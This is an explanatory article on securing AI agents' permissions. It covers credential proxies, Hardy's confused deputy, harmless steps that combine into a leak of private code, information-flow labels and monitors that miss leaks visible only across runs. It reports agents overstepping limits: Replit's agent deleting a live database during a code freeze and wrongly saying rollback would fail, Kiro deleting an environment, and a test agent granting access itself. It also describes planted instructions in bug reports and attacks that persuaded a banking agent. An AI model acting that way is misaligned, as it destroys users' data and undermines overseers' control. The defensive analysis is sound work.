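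The administrator can also limit the permissions that Claude requests when members connect through the identity provider, and narrow them further for particular roles. The agent can then do only what both those permissions and the member's own permissions allow. If Claude requests only permission to read tickets, the agent can't update one, even though Dana can. The administrator can't set limits finer than the permissions the service offers.

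### Credential proxies and their limit

A credential proxy adds the password or token to a request after the request leaves the agent, as Anthropic's proxy does for GitHub in cloud sessions. Otsuka and colleagues describe a version called a token vault, in which the agent holds only a reference to the credential. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' gateway keeps the tokens of people who log in interactively and gives the client a session identifier.

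Agents read a lot of untrusted text, which is a strong reason to keep credentials in a proxy. Because the agent never holds the credentials, it can't publish them if a planted instruction tells it to, and they can't end up in a log, a commit or the model's context by accident. The company can also replace a credential in one place without updating every laptop. A stolen session identifier may still work for a while, but only through the proxy, where the company can cancel it.

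A proxy can refuse some requests, as Anthropic's does when a cloud session tries to reach another repository. Kumar and colleagues similarly use a gateway to control which tools a person or agent may use, and leave the connected system to control which data they may access. Neither the gateway nor the connected system can determine whether the request is what the user wanted. Otsuka and colleagues point out that authentication in general has the same limit, because an agent with a valid credential can go beyond its task a moment after the check.

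A proxy could have kept the PocketOS agent from finding the API key it used to delete the production database. But if the agent had been allowed to manage that database through the proxy, the proxy would have added the right credential to the deletion request and forwarded it.

A proxy also concentrates risk, since anyone who breaks into it may be able to use every credential it holds. The company can reduce the damage by giving each stored credential few permissions. For Dana's ticket, the proxy might hold a credential that can update tickets but not delete them. The proxy and Jira would still let the agent mark the wrong ticket as resolved, because the credential allows updates.

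## Why permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

When the agent marks the wrong ticket as resolved, a single action causes the harm, and a narrower credential could have prevented it. Other harms come only from combining actions that are each acceptable alone.

Dana's company also publishes an open-source library on GitHub, where anyone can report a bug. Dana asks the agent to look into a report about wrong due dates and reply to the person who sent it. The agent has to read the public report, read the private invoice code and post a public reply. Dana and the agent both have permission to do all three. But if the reply quotes the private code, the company has disclosed it even though every permission check passed.

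### One decision per action

Let A be the set of actions that Dana's roles, credentials and permission rules allow. A system that decides each action separately approves a sequence whenever every action in it belongs to A:

```
allowed(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)  =  a₁ ∈ A  and  a₂ ∈ A  and  …  and  aₙ ∈ A
```

The administrator chooses which actions to permit, and the agent decides which of them to take, in what order and with what content. If every action in a harmful sequence is permitted, the administrator can block the sequence only by forbidding one of those actions, which also blocks every harmless sequence that uses it.

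The agent can take Dana's three actions in six orders. It can leak private code only if it reads the code before it posts, which happens in three of the six. In one of the harmless orders, it reads the report, posts a request for more detail and then opens the private code. The formula gives the same answer for all six orders. Even in the three risky ones, whether code leaks depends on what the agent writes in the reply.

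*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation, a series of individually authorised calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. It doesn't require exploiting a software flaw. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the Swiss company Invariant Labs found a combination like Dana's in GitHub's connector and attributed it to the architecture rather than the connector's code.

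Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They gave Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited total. The agent exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made no measurable difference, with 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

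A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total, even without a guard. How often the failure occurs therefore depends on the model, so a company that switches models may start to see it without changing any permissions.

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several steps. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a test in which each prompt scored below 2% for harmfulness when judged alone, but the complete sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models.

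### Permission to edit and permission to run

Dana's rule for `npm test` already permitted any program that the agent wrote into the tests. The same holds for every script that the agent can both edit and run:

```
edit(script) ∈ A  and  run(script) ∈ A
    ⟹  the agent can run anything the sandbox allows
```

The list of permitted commands is then a poor guide to what the agent can do. If the agent can edit the tests, a policy that allows only the test command lets it do much the same things as a policy that allows forty commands. The actual limit is set by the sandbox, or by Dana's user account if there is no sandbox.

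Removing either permission would close the gap, but developers use coding agents to change code and test the change. A company can protect some scripts, for example by keeping deployment scripts in a folder the agent cannot write to, but it cannot do this for the code and tests the agent is supposed to fix. The sandbox limits therefore have to be acceptable even if the agent runs the most harmful program those limits allow.

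### Hardy's confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

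One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, even though the customer did not.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which one it was using. It needed Tymshare's authority to write the statistics but should have used only the customer's authority to write the debugging output.

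Dana's agent is in a similar position when it reads the public bug report. It acts with Dana's authority on text written by a stranger who has no rights in the private repository. If the report contains planted instructions and the model follows them, the stranger can use Dana's access. The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler, because text in a bug report can influence which action the agent takes and what it writes, while Tymshare's customer could choose only a file name.

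Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have had no capability for them.

Capabilities would only partly help Dana's company. Without a capability for the payroll repository, the agent could not open it, even if a bug report contained instructions to do so. But Dana's task requires access to both the private code and the public page, and the model combines information from both when it writes the reply.

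### Oversteps without an attacker

The same disclosure can happen when nobody has planted malicious instructions, so a filter for them would not catch every case. The person who reported the bug might ask why the dates were wrong, and the agent might quote the faulty function to make the answer clearer.

Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes an overstep of this kind in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. A test agent was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

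In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly used access it already had to delete a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). A code freeze in force at the time was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but it evidently did not restrict the agent's access to the database.

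Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said that a rollback would not work. The agent also said it had panicked, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its actions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

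Accounts of the other incident, at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, conflict. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in a Reuters story carried by The Standard, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and not AI. It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the interruption was brief and affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon denied that a second incident the newspaper described had affected AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the tools reportedly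 had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

Both explanations can be true, since an agent can make a bad choice within a role that is too broad. But in both incidents, the agent's access allowed the deletion that did the damage, so a narrower permission could have prevented it. The incidents are good evidence that broad access is dangerous, but they provide little evidence about combinations of harmless steps.

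### Whether finer roles would solve the problem

The obvious remedy, given Amazon's explanation, is to give each agent a narrower role. This works when the task never needs the dangerous action. An agent that fixes invoice dates, for example, can do its job without permission to delete a production database.

The public reply is harder because the task needs all three permissions. The company could put access to private code in one role and public posting in another, but an agent with only one of those roles could not finish the task. If Dana held both roles, additive rules would combine their permissions again. Dana could instead post the reply by hand, which lets a person check the text before it is published but means the agent doesn't complete the whole task.

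The number of possible roles also grows quickly. With n permissions there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for Dana's three permissions, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A company would need only a small fraction of these, but someone would have to choose one for each kind of task before the agent has investigated the problem. They could leave out a permission the agent needs to finish the task, or make the role so broad that it allows the risky combination again.

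According to Hardy, each permission Tymshare added to its rules for opening files created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last version of the rules he wrote down combined its conditions with fourteen "ands" and "ors".

A role can also match the agent's plan exactly and still be broader than the task requires. In their November survey of research in the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that has to prepare a report. It could process approved records locally, or it could send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it receives, but the first produces an adequate report and discloses less data. They therefore recommend that the agent look first for a plan that fits its existing permissions and request more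 only if it finds none.

### Checks before each call

Zhou and Zhang divide the proposed remedies into four families. The table gives their main assumptions in simplified form.

| Family | What it controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | How a written rule or a task becomes a set of restrictions | The restrictions match what people intended |
| Identity and delegation | Who acts for whom, and within what limits | Services check the limits and learn when they change |
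| Action and resource enforcement | Tool calls, files and network requests | The checks cover every route to the resource |
| Information-flow control | Where data may go after the agent reads it | The labels on the data are accurate |

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes a check from the third family. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists its capabilities and limits, such as a maximum payment. Before every tool call, ordinary program code compares the request with the passport and a written policy. The agent cannot proceed if the policy service is unavailable. The method resembles the deny rules in Claude Code, but it can also check values such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

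Uchibeke tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, where people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Of the attempts, 74.6% of 788 succeeded under a permissive policy and none of 879 succeeded under the strictest one.

That result is less impressive than it looks because the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a payment limit of $0. It shows that persuading the model does not change a fixed check's decision, but not that a policy can permit useful transfers while blocking harmful ones. The participants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the product.

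Uchibeke acknowledges that the system can miss a harmful sequence because it checks each call independently. For example, several small transfers might each stay below the per-payment limit but together exceed the total the company intended to allow. A draft of the next version keeps running totals to detect this, much like the successful guard in Pandey and colleagues' calendar experiment. A running total would not help with Dana's reply, because a single post can disclose the code.

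The quality of the written policy matters just as much. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into fixed checks, and reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With Google's Gemma model, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero in banking tasks and from 70.5% to zero in Slack tasks.

Some harmful actions complied with the policy. Planted instructions diverted payments to existing payees, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks. In a travel task, an agent running on a Llama model emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned. The written policy did not forbid this, so the check did not block it.

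### Authority for a single task

A company can also grant authority for one task instead of a standing role. In Vuppala's proposed design, an employee, Emily, asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her the exact request, and she confirms it. The system then records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent does not use it, and the receiving system accepts it only once.

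If the agent instead tries to grant the access itself, the application refuses, because a separate service holds the credential for changing permissions. That refusal would have stopped the overstep in Vuppala's test, whether urgency, a planted instruction or the model's own reasoning had caused it. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can already describe one action on one resource. Vuppala reports no trial of the complete design.

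In Dana's case, the record would name the bug report and allow one public reply, so the agent could not post anywhere else or post twice. The reply could still contain private code. Preventing that depends on Dana reading the exact text carefully before confirming it.

A bug fix is also less predictable than a request for access, because the agent has to explore the code before it knows which steps are necessary. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising this work in stages. The company would first permit limited exploration. The agent would then look for a plan within its existing authority and request separate approval for any expansion of that authority. They present this as a direction for research, not a tested method.

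They also argue that the agent should treat information and permission differently. Dana's agent can use the bug report to learn which date was wrong, but not as permission to open another repository or send the answer to another person, because the report's writer cannot approve either. To apply this distinction, a system has to track where each piece of information came from, even after the model has summarised it.

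Splitting a task among several agents can also produce a forbidden result. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company receives two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the record and reserving the purchase have to happen as a single step, or both agents could claim the same allowance.

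### Delegation rules based on relationships

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, represent authority as a network of relationships among people, agents and resources. A relationship might state that Alice can view a project folder, or that Alice has delegated work to a planning agent until midnight. The system consults the current network whenever an agent requests access, instead of relying only on permissions fixed in a token:

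```
agents that may view a folder =
    agents with an active session in the folder's scope
    ∩ agents whose delegation leads back to a person who may view it
```

A session places an agent in one part of the organisation, such as web development. If Alice's delegation expires or the session ends, the agent fails the next check. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can gain access only if all the required relationships exist. An organisation can add the rules to its existing permission system without changing what people can do.

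In the main example, Alice's planning agent gives one coding agent permission to read design documents and another permission to change the repository. If a document contains an instruction to push the code to production, the reading agent cannot obey it because it has no access to the repository. The planted text can still influence what the agent reports, but it does not expand the agent's permissions.

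Dana's company could similarly divide the work between an agent that reads private code and one that posts replies, but a coordinating agent would have to pass findings between them. The rules control who can open a folder and don't check what messages contain. Every access check could therefore succeed even if the coordinator sent private code to the posting agent.

Ibrahim and Li measured speed but did not test attacks. In their largest test, with about 786,000 relationships, a typical check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, mainly because a few requests were much slower.

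### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control addresses Dana's case more directly, because it attaches restrictions to data and preserves them as the data moves. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give each piece of data a list of permitted destinations. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists:

```
Private code may go to:     Dana's screen, the private repository
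Public report may go to:    Dana's screen, the private repository, the public page
Reply based on both:        Dana's screen, the private repository
```

ChainCaps blocks the reply because the public page is not on the list of allowed destinations for the private code. Summarising or rewording the code does not add the page to that list. The same rule applies whether the agent is following a planted instruction or making a mistake while trying to help.

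The lists also stay short when there are many destinations, because each destination needs only one yes-or-no entry. A system with one label per piece of data, such as "confidential" or "public", would need a separate label for every possible set of destinations, which could mean 1,024 labels for ten destinations.

ChainCaps cannot detect which parts of the model's context influenced a reply, so it treats them all as if they did. Once Dana's agent has read the private code, ChainCaps would block even a public message that only thanks the reporter. In difficult but harmless test cases, it wrongly blocked 45% of the work. Starting each task with a clean context reduced this to 20%. A company can also issue a single-use signed token to release one message, but somebody must again decide whether that message is safe.

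Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 25% and 68% of the time without ChainCaps and at most 4.8% with it. The agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. The researchers chose tasks that focus on dangerous combinations, so these rates do not indicate how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

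The results depended heavily on who described the tools and their permitted data flows. Descriptions written by experts blocked every attack in a separate test, and those written with a checklist blocked 90.9%. Naive descriptions blocked only 27.3% and let the agents complete just half of the harmless tasks. A company that adopts such a system without enough expertise could therefore get both weak protection and a less useful agent.

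ChainCaps does not fully cover coding agents, because it works as a proxy for MCP tools and can track only the data that passes through it. Some of the remaining attacks involved writing a script to run later or passing data between terminal commands. Permission to edit and run files therefore weakens even a system designed to control combinations of steps, unless the operating system restricts what the agent's programs can reach.

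### Leaks that appear only when runs are compared

Private information can influence a public message without appearing in it. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling agent that may share when a user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. If a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, the agent offers slot 10, but if it holds a confidential interview, the agent offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so either message is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them reveals something about the private reason.

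The policy here concerns pairs of runs. If two runs have the same request and the same permitted information, their public messages should also match:

```
same request and same permitted information
    ⟹  same public message
```

A single run cannot violate this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. So a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must accept every run, including both runs in a leaking pair. Pandey and colleagues prove that this is true however intelligent the monitor is.

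They illustrated the result by using nine language models as monitors. When the models judged the scheduling agent's actions one at a time, eight never blocked the leaking runs in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, about as often as it did in harmless runs. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, Kimi-K2.6 and seven others detected the leak in every trial, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30.

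A company can detect such leaks in three ways. It can accept false alarms, for example by blocking all public messages after the agent has read private data. It can test the agent in advance on pairs of cases that differ only in the private information, or it can compare runs while the agent is in use. The company can also prevent leaks by having a separate run write the public message using only the information it may disclose. In Dana's case, an agent that had never seen the private code could write the reply, though it might not be able to explain the bug.

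For most companies, this risk is smaller than the risk of an agent copying private code into a public message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak code this way in any of 80 test runs, so its leak rate on that task is probably below about 4%. But that result depends on the model's behaviour, which may change with the next model.

Pandey and colleagues also assessed six existing designs against eight classes of failure. Approving each tool call covered none. Fides, which labels data by confidentiality and reliability, covered seven, though with false alarms for one of them. No design covered leaks that appear only when someone compares runs. The researchers relied on published descriptions, so the actual programs may perform worse.

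### Restrictions lost between systems

A company can combine several of these remedies, but each system has to pass the full restriction on to the next. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that credential properly and would still let the agent send something else to Bob.

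Dana's permission could lose its conditions in the same way. The company might approve one reply, containing no private code, to one bug report, while the agent receives a GitHub token that allows posts on any report in the repository. GitHub cannot enforce conditions it never receives, so the harness or a proxy would have to check them before sending the request.

As Zhou and Zhang state the requirement, the approved policy must permit everything that the credentials and checks make possible. To test this, the company needs an accurate description of what each tool can do, including where it sends data. That description can become outdated without any visible change. For example, a tool that formats text could start sending that text to an outside service on every call while keeping the same name and inputs.

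Revocation has similar gaps. If Dana withdraws approval while a request to GitHub is in progress, the agent may have no record of whether GitHub has already posted the reply. Revoking the token prevents another attempt but does not cancel a request that GitHub has accepted. The company can check GitHub and delete the reply if it was posted, but it cannot retrieve the code from anyone who has already read it.
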